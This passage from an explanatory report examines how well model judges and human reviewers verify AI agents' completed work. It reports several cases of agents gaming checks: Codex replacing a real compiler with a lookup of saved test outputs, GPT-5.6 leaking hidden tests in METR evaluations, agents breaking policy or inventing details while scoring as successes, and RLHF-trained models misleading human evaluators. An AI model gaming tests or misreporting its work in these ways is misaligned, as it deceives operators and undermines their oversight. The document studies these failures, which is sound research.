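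The kind of failure probably matters more than the number. Advani's main comparison included only failures in which the agent had claimed success, and left out the honest failures in the test set. In CUA-Recovery, many failures are obvious. One agent waited 96 times for a command it had never managed to type, and another clicked the same spot more than 60 times without placing an order. But obvious failures can't explain the results on iPrefBench, where agreement was highest even though many of the failures were smooth bookings with the wrong details.

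The explanation that best fits the pattern is whether the judge had a rubric written in advance. Both of the judges that matched people closely had one, so they only had to look for an outcome that someone else had already specified. Im's judges first had to decide what the agent should have done, which is the hardest part of the work. This may also be why the policy document didn't help, because it sets out general rules for every customer and the judge still has to work out what they require in a particular case.

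In one contrary result, Advani gave judges the full specification of each task, which is close to an answer key, and they still did badly. Those judges were older models, and they gave one overall verdict instead of marking separate items, so either difference could explain the result. The model's age clearly matters on its own. With the same transcripts and no rubric, kappa was 0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.46 for Sol.

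None of these experiments tested the effect of a task-specific rubric directly, by having the same current model judge the same runs with and without one. From the results so far, a good completion judge probably needs both a recent model and a rubric. Without a rubric, Sol was much better than its predecessors but still passed three in ten failed runs.

### When the verdict goes back to the agent

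In a loop, a judge's verdict is useful only if the agent can do something with it. Im tested this with what the study calls gates, which check each proposed change to the database before the agent makes it. GPT-4.1-mini did the checking, with the policy in its instructions. Im compared runs without a check to three versions that added to one another:

- The first recorded the objection but let the change go ahead.
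- The second sent the objection back to the agent, which could revise its proposal up to twice, after which the last version went ahead.
- The third blocked the change if the revised proposal still failed, and ended the run.

Without any check, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs, nearly all of them in the airline tasks. Even the strictest version of the check didn't reduce this significantly. It seemed to do harm in one combination, GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where 17 matched pairs of runs went from right to wrong about changing the database and only 4 went from wrong to right. That difference could be chance, given the number of comparisons.

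Im traced two of the failures through the logs. To keep the prompt short, the harness had given the checking model only the 20 most recent messages, or 8 if the total was still too long, and had cut each message to 800 characters. In one run, a customer wanted to change a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the harness cut it off. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and the harness ended the run. In the other run, the shortened history left out the customer proving their identity. After three rejections, the agent stopped without making the changes that the customer was entitled to.

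Tool results were longer in the retail tasks, where 59% exceeded the limit, compared with 28% in the airline tasks. This could explain why the checks did worse in retail, but Im didn't fix the fault and rerun the experiment, so the size of its effect is unknown. No revision could have passed the check in these two runs, because the agent's proposals weren't the problem. Harnesses that shorten the transcript before a completion judge reads it, as Hermes does by default, risk the same kind of error.

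Even a correct objection may not lead an agent to fix its work. Hu and colleagues took runs in which an agent had already made a mistake and had the same agent continue from that point without a warning. The six agents recognised that something was wrong in at most 44% of cases, and the rate varied with the agent and with how long ago the mistake had happened. When they recognised it, they completed the task 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% when they did not. They often remarked on the problem but left the faulty data in place, or repaired one of its effects and missed the others.

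Those agents had to find the error themselves, and a judge that identified the error and the data it had affected would give them much more information. But the small difference between 15.6% and 12.2% suggests that detection is only part of the difficulty. Mistakes also get harder to repair with time. GPT-5.5 noticed more mistakes after 25 steps than after 20, because the consequences had become easier to see, but it completed fewer of the tasks. By then, the agent could no longer see the screenshot that showed the original mistake. This is a reason to run the judge at intermediate points in a long job, before too much of the agent's work depends on a faulty step.

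### Whose verdict the judge is matching

If people's labels are unreliable, agreement with them is a weak test of a judge. Im and the second annotator agreed fairly well on whether a task had been handled correctly, with a kappa of 0.69. On whether the agent had followed the policy, they agreed on 65% of runs, with a kappa of only 0.32. After meeting to settle on a narrower definition, they independently relabelled all 120 runs. Raw agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both had become more lenient, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

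The labelers settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting. Measured against those final labels, none of the judges assessed policy compliance better than a rule that calls every run compliant. It would be unfair to blame only the judges, because a model has no stable answer to match when two people reading the same document can't agree on what it requires. The results on whether the task was handled correctly are more trustworthy, and they held up when Im left out every label that had needed a meeting.

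A detailed rubric makes people agree more, which partly explains the high figures in the favourable studies. The annotators in CUA-Recovery read the judge's rules before they marked the runs. Their agreement with the judge shows that the model applies those rules the same way they do, which is useful to an operator who wants a judge to follow a rubric. But the rubric may still leave out things the operator cares about.

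None of these studies asked people who had set a task for their own purposes whether they were satisfied with the result. Ning and colleagues come closest, because their rubrics include what the user wanted but didn't say. They could write those rubrics only because the user is fictional and they had recorded the user's preferences in a file.

The shop's owner has no such file. A rubric for the checkout job would probably have one item for latency and one for the correctness tests. A judge and an annotator who both used it would agree completely that the version with stale prices was finished.

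## Whether meeting the written condition gives the operator what was wanted

A judge that reads the rubric correctly should approve the work if checkout takes less than 120 ms and the correctness tests pass, but the shop's owner might still object for one of three reasons.

The condition may have been incomplete. Perhaps the owner also wanted current prices and would have said so if asked. Or the agent may have gamed the condition, for example by writing code that recognises the benchmark's test purchases and answers them from a stored list, so that checkout gets faster only for the benchmark. Or the owner may have changed their mind, perhaps because 120 ms seemed good enough when they wrote the goal but a competitor has since reached 60 ms.

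These causes overlap, because a condition that covered everything would also rule out the stored list. They are worth separating because the evidence of the problem is in different places. Anyone who opens the code can see the stored list. A requirement the owner forgot to mention may be in another document or only in the owner's head. If the owner changes their mind later, there is no evidence to find when the agent starts work.

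### Code that passes its tests and is still turned down

Open-source software is a good place to measure the gap because each project has maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from such projects that grades solutions automatically by running tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

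Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

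Maintainers rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking code elsewhere in the project or not fixing the reported problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for this last reason. In those cases the tests were too weak, because they passed changes that didn't do what was requested. OpenAI found the same problem with some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro. Rejections for style are different, because the maintainers expected a certain style that the request never mentioned.

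The gap might be smaller for an agent in a loop. These agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after a complaint, whereas a human contributor could, and METR doesn't claim that they lacked the ability to satisfy the maintainers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that even tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months. The gap varied from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so some of that difference may reflect that person's taste.

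Newer models still fall short of what maintainers want, at least on hard tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it isn't neutral. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. CodeSOTA, a benchmark tracker, lists a score of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. This score doesn't measure the same gap as METR's study, because there is no matching score from tests alone. The benchmark does show that maintainers can write down much of what they usually take for granted, but Cognition says they spent more than 40 hours on each task, and few operators would spend that long on a completion condition.

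A merge doesn't show that the operator got what was wanted either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest.

### Conditions that were true before the work began

Operators without tests may ask the agent to write some, but a condition based on those tests may check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit oracles, the parts of a test that determine whether a result is right. Such a test may still fail if the program crashes, but it won't detect that the program calculated a wrong price.

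*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by agents that, like the shop's, were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement when the researchers measured it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. If the completion condition had been "the new tests pass", those 17 jobs would have met it without any change to the program. Running each new test on the faulty code first, as Macedo advises, would have revealed this in minutes.

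### Successes that broke the rules

A condition can also leave out how the agent should do the work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, the source of Advani's range of 27% to 78% for "corrupt success", added six requirements to τ-bench's own measure of success, which depends mainly on the end state:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms, also 1 or 0, record whether the agent obeyed the company's policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to do, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. If any term is 0, U′ is 0.

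| Agent | Retail, benchmark's score | Retail, with procedure | Airline, benchmark's score | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral's model beat Kimi's on the benchmark's own score but did worse when the models also had to follow procedure. Consistency also fell under this requirement. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the tasks, but on only 24% when every attempt had to follow procedure.

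Many of these violations would leave the database looking normal. Mistral's model made arithmetic errors when it told customers about refunds, and it invented flight details. The reservation in the system can be correct even when the customer was given wrong information.

The exact percentages call for some caution. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. People confirmed 89% of 150 sampled assessments, and about 94% to 95% of the 131 corrupt successes it reported in the airline tasks. But confirming a reported violation is easier than finding one independently, and Im's two annotators, working separately, often disagreed about whether an agent had followed policy. Checking the reported violations also doesn't show how many the judge missed. The formula gives an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden refund, so an operator might well accept some runs that the formula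 rejects.

Most of the rules these agents broke were in the company's written policy. The agents had been given that policy, but the benchmark's check left much of it out. This kind of incomplete condition is easier to fix than the one in the stale-prices case, because the judge can read the policy too.

### Research that ran but didn't answer the question

A research task is harder to specify than a refund. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent had to write a paper good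 enough for a leading AI conference, and one or more of the original paper's authors reviewed the result.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Each supplied code to reproduce its results. If the condition had been that the experiments run and the results can be reproduced, both papers would have met it. But the reviewers rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

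David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the agent had chosen which results to report after seeing them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model before concluding that no useful signal existed. The failure of those few didn't justify that conclusion. The agent had also changed the task, because it was asked for a detector and instead wrote a paper arguing that there couldn't be one. Both reviewers complained that the data were narrow and the writing was nearly impossible to understand.

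Model reviewers mostly agreed that the papers weren't good enough. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review models never recommended acceptance, though they were milder than the human reviewers and usually gave a "weak reject". They found many of the same faults but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

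Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and something close to a completion gate. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the harness restarted the work. The reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, correctly in the researchers' view, until the agent had spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The paper had many of the same weaknesses. In this case, the judge applied a standard close enough to the operator's to prevent a false pass, but its feedback didn't lead to a good paper.

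Two research questions are too few to establish how often this happens. An agent that succeeded on 70% of such questions would still fail both about 9% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's designers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the review models would have recognised a good one.

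### When the agent works towards the check

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that any of the research agents tried to fool their reviewers. In other work, a loop can favour an agent that tries to fool its reviewer, because the loop repeatedly rewards whatever raises the score.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programs that agents had to write, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which the agent never saw, combined those features as a real user would. For a program c, the gap between its two pass rates is

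Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test is the pass rate on the hidden ones. The hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, so a program that really followed it should do equally well on both.

Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to improve next. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size explains only part of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

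The most extreme example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the saved output for each test. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop replaced the real compiler with the lookup code because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

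Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but found deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns added by the code for joining tables. The stale prices are the same kind of fault, since the cache and the price list each work on their own.

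Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. Closer human supervision didn't remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude had written under continuous human guidance, with a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs to check its work. The compiler passed that entire suite, but it passed only 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of its failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that accepts two. The original suite contained only valid programs. Half of the hidden tests came from that suite, so the 83.3% probably overstates the compiler's quality.

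Longer loops can make the problem worse. In an earlier study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Asking the agent to check its work for signs of reward hacking reduced the number of cases at some settings but not at others. On a second set of tasks, one version of this self-review was followed by more cases.

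### How the definition of a pass decides the result

If an agent reaches the target by a trick, someone has to decide whether that counts. METR (2026) faced this question in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In some of METR's software tasks, the model concealed code in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

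METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. This is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

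The model's work was the same in all three calculations. A judge that checks only whether the answer is correct would apply the most generous of these rules, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. METR's merge study had a milder version of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers, though those estimates are unstable.

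METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. An operator can include a similar rule in a completion condition, but some cases will remain unclear. For example, storing prices in a cache is an ordinary way to speed up a checkout, but whether it counts as cheating depends on what the shop needs.

### What an operator changed during a loop

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an operator who steps in during the loop adds much beyond the judges' feedback, using an agent that designs benchmarks for other AI research agents. On each iteration, the agent proposed ten tasks, other models tried to solve them, and a model judged whether the benchmark was valid, correct, feasible, useful and acceptable overall. The agent aimed to make the tasks harder, so lower scores from the models solving them were better,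 but a version qualified only if it passed all five judgements.

With only judges' feedback and solvers' results to work from, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own model scored 90 out of 100. When a person gave it a one-sentence direction for a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, the score fell to 84.4. With detailed instructions and a selection of source material, it fell to 43.5. The last benchmark was also the hardest for a model that took no part in the loop, which scored 80, 81 and 39.1 on the three. Many operators would type about one sentence as a goal, and here one sentence made little difference.

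A second comparison shows more precisely what the operator contributed. The agent was building a benchmark about bugs that quietly make a model's training less effective, and after five iterations it had stopped making much progress. Li and colleagues continued the run twice from the same point, once with advice from a person and once without. The person told the agent to set jobs that last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaves. The agent's own model scored 64.2 on the best version of the benchmark made with this advice, compared with 88.1 without it.

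The operator's three instructions were about how to build the benchmark and didn't change what it should measure. Both final versions passed all five judgements, so both met the judges' condition, but they differed in how well the agent had done the job. A person with experience of building benchmarks knew what to try next. The judges did catch leaked answers and an infeasible set of tasks, which would have looked like progress from the scores alone.

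The experiment is small, and the fully autonomous result comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. The first comparison therefore varies both the benchmark and the amount of help. One model also acted as designer, solver and judge, and a judge from another company might have given better feedback. The continued run is a fairer test, but Li and colleagues report only one such run.

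### What a better judge could fix

A better judge is most promising when an agent has gamed the condition, because the evidence is in the work. Anyone who read the fake compiler would see that it contained a list of answers. Such evidence is hard to find in a long record. Li and colleagues also asked models to identify the commands that research agents had used to game their scores, in 169 transcripts that typically contained one such command among 264. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. The F1 score falls both when a model misses commands that gamed the score and when it flags ones that didn't.

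A completion gate's task is easier, since it only has to detect that something is wrong, not find the exact command. But every transcript in that test contained a hack, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would reject work done without hacking. The researchers also inserted most of the hacks themselves, partly because agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it. This suggests that operators should include such a rule, though it won't always work, since some of what METR counted as cheating was already against the rules of the task.

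Incomplete conditions probably account for more of the gap than gaming does, at least in software, and a better judge can fix only some of them. The judge can read a company's policy, a program's specification or a project's style guide, and reject work that violates them. If nobody has written the requirement down, it has to guess, as Rajasekaran's planner would. It would then reject work that meets the stated condition, sometimes wrongly, because another shop may change its prices only at midnight. A judge with more freedom to look beyond the condition will catch more of what the operator forgot, but it will also reject more work that the operator would have accepted.

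When an operator changes their mind, a judge can't fix the problem by applying the old condition more accurately. If the shop's owner now wants 60 ms, a judge that passes 110 ms has applied the written goal correctly, and only the owner can replace that goal. None of these studies measured how often operators change their minds. METR's baseline may include some cases, because the maintainers were reviewing old changes, and a project's standards can change after it merges something. METR treats the 32% they turned down as noise, and its data can't separate noise from changed standards.

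## How reliable the operator's own review is

Operators have the final word on what they wanted, but they have no special authority on what the agent delivered. For example, only the shop's owner can decide whether customers may pay yesterday's prices for a few hours. But an owner who reads only the agent's closing message will be wrong about whether the agent ran the benchmark, as anyone else would be.

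Researchers usually compare model judges with labels from people who had time to read carefully, but a model that replaces an operator only needs to match the review that operator would have given. If an operator reviews a randomly chosen share c of the work and notices a share d of the faults in it, they catch c × d of all the faults. For example, an operator who checks two-thirds of the jobs and notices half the faults in them catches a third of the total. A judge that reads every job could match this by noticing a third of the faults. In practice, operators look harder at risky changes, so the faults they catch probably matter more than average. But researchers have started to measure c and d, and both can be low.

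### Trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 online workers use an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. For each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had a flaw. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and one group only watched. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

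People trusted most plans, whether correct or flawed. The published figures imply that those who only watched trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so their trust hardly depended on whether a plan was right. Across all four groups, people's trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the original plan was correct, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest judge in Im's study, similarly passed 89% of the failed runs.

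The lowest of these figures are a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the assistant still got the right result from it 78% of the time when it worked alone, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step, but the software carried out only one action per step. The plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

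Giving people more control didn't make their trust more accurate. Letting them edit the plan for the currency task raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged plans that had been fine. Success at setting an alarm fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan but not the actions. Approving each action helped most with a trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, but even there success rose from 6% to only 23%.

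These participants were doing someone else's errands for a bonus of five pence per correct result. An operator spending their own money might read more closely. But participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the result was correct, so practice alone may not help.

### Work that training has made more convincing

Nobody had trained that assistant to win people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a standard method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model to predict those ratings.

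One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. "Wrong answers accepted" in the table is the human false-pass rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

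| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models barely became more accurate. In the first row, people reading the trained model's output did worse than chance. Evaluators put in no less effort after training. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first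 test.

Critics now dispute whether ordinary training would have this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that assigned rewards never saw the passages. Neither model could learn what a correct answer looked like, so the model being trained could earn rewards only by being persuasive. When the critics repeated the second reading experiment with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the part with human evaluators.

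In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen's team replies that training software often cuts text short and that real people can't check long documents in limited time either. The second point describes reviewers fairly, but it doesn't support the claim that standard training misleads people, because most developers would consider a missing passage a bug. The programming result is better supported. The software cut off some of the programming problems too, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

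The figures from before the training are the most useful for judging operators, and the dispute hardly affects them. Motivated people with relevant skills and a few minutes per item accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers from models not yet trained for approval. The later figures point to a risk when an agent keeps revising its work until a person approves it, because this also selects for mistakes the person doesn't notice.

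### When the amount of work doubles

A reviewer can only catch faults in work they look at. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year, and gave engineers AI tools without spending limits. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. Total changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to deal with.

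| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers are unlikely to have read so much more code as carefully as before. Still, a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment.

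The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of changes that reverted an earlier one stayed flat or fell a little. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Hao He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if the company had started merging obviously broken code, someone would have had to remove it.

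Flat rates show much less about the quality of review. Reviewers decide what merges, so if they become more lenient, worse code will merge at the same rate. Reverts come closer to an independent check, but only for faults that someone notices and considers bad enough to undo the whole change. If the shop discovered its stale prices, it would probably fix the cache and keep the rest of the change. Neither rate can show why quality held up, if it did. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the code may have improved, or the human reviews the company gave up may never have caught much. The last explanation would most favour replacing reviewers with a model, but the company's data can't separate it from the others.

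Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written changes after the mandate. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise finds that changes from four of the five agents it covers attract more comments than human ones, although projects merge them faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, finds that most open-source changes people made together with AI closed without any explicit review, and that people who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

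The largest of these comparisons, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The median rate for AI changes was 8.1 points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few heavy users may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% if the comparison includes only projects active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

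Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, examined 40,214 proposed changes and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged a change, for people and agents alike. This isn't necessarily a bias, since good contributors write better code. But a reviewer who relies on reputation has less reason to read the code closely, and an agent's reputation comes from earlier work that may have been easier.

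### What users approve, reject and interrupt

Claude Code prompts its users for permission many times a day, and they approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they review badly, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

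The company that makes the classifier designed this test and used it to justify a new default setting. A fair comparison also requires the rate at which each side blocked harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop 100% of the dangerous ones. There is also less to judge in a single command than in a finished job. The fall from 17% to 5% is still relevant to judging completion, because it compares people with themselves. An operator whom the agent asks after every iteration is in much the same position as those testers.

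The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Another explanation is that a plan contains more to object to than a prompt does. These users behave very differently from the online workers who trusted 86% of flawed plans, perhaps because the projects are their own and they know what they want. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they find the plans' faults.

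Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted more often. These findings don't establish how well people supervise. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the caveat that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting to suit their preferences. Interruption rates also don't measure whether the interruptions were justified, or how many errors passed without one. According to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. The longest turns ran for over 45 minutes, and few people will have watched one from start to finish.

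### A person, a model, or both

Combining the two is an obvious remedy, but the result depends on who can overrule whom. The figures from Anthropic's test allow an estimate, assuming that people and the classifier miss commands independently. If either can block a command, together they stop 1 − 0.864 × 0.11, or about 90%, hardly more than the classifier alone. If the classifier only flags commands, and a person decides about the flagged ones as the testers did, they stop 0.89 × 0.136, or about 12%. Real people would presumably take a warning more seriously than this second estimate assumes, and the share of commands stopped depends heavily on whether they do.

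People may also trust a model too much. Gaole He and colleagues cite Si and colleagues, who found that when people checked facts with a language model's help, convincing explanations led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that people can learn how far to trust an AI's advice without making better decisions. To make better decisions, the person has to know something the AI doesn't.

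Wen and colleagues list several ways a model could help a reviewer, including critiques, test cases and debates between models. They add that most studies of these methods, except an early study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues, never tested them on subtle errors that look convincing. An operator most needs help with errors of that kind.

Evidence from everyday use is hard to interpret. At Hao He's company, the share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell as AI review spread. Reviewers may have been deferring to the tool, or they may have had no time, and both are likely. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merge at a rate about 4% higher than others at any given moment, but that the rate is 21.5% lower when a bot wrote the change. Copilot's comments may help maintainers find faults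 in the bots' work, or bots may submit worse changes. The study is observational, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

Assistance probably helps reviewers detect problems when they can check it quickly, but encourages them to defer to it when checking would mean redoing the work. The shop's owner can confirm a judge's finding that the transcript contains no benchmark run with a search that takes seconds, but most owners will accept a confident four-paragraph explanation of why the new cache is safe. It also matters whether reviewers form their own views before seeing the automated analysis. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro did so, and they found more broken tasks than OpenAI's agents did. If they had read the analysis first, they might have stopped at the agents' list.

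### Finding faults and knowing what was wanted

A model could plausibly find faults better than most operators. It can compare every requirement with the evidence, open every file, and apply the same standard to the fiftieth job as to the first. Human reviewers, even experts, are not very reliable. Maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had already merged, and Im's annotators barely agreed on whether an agent had followed a written policy.

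A model can review work less reliably than a person, even though people's own reviews are often poor. OpenAI's engineers attributed more than twice as many broken tasks to inadequate tests as the agents did, and the model reviewers in Kirgis's study mixed a paper's fatal faults with trivial ones. The people in those two studies were specialists with time to think. A current model is more likely to outperform an operator who glances at a summary between meetings than an expert who spends an afternoon on the work, and for most jobs it would replace the first kind of review.

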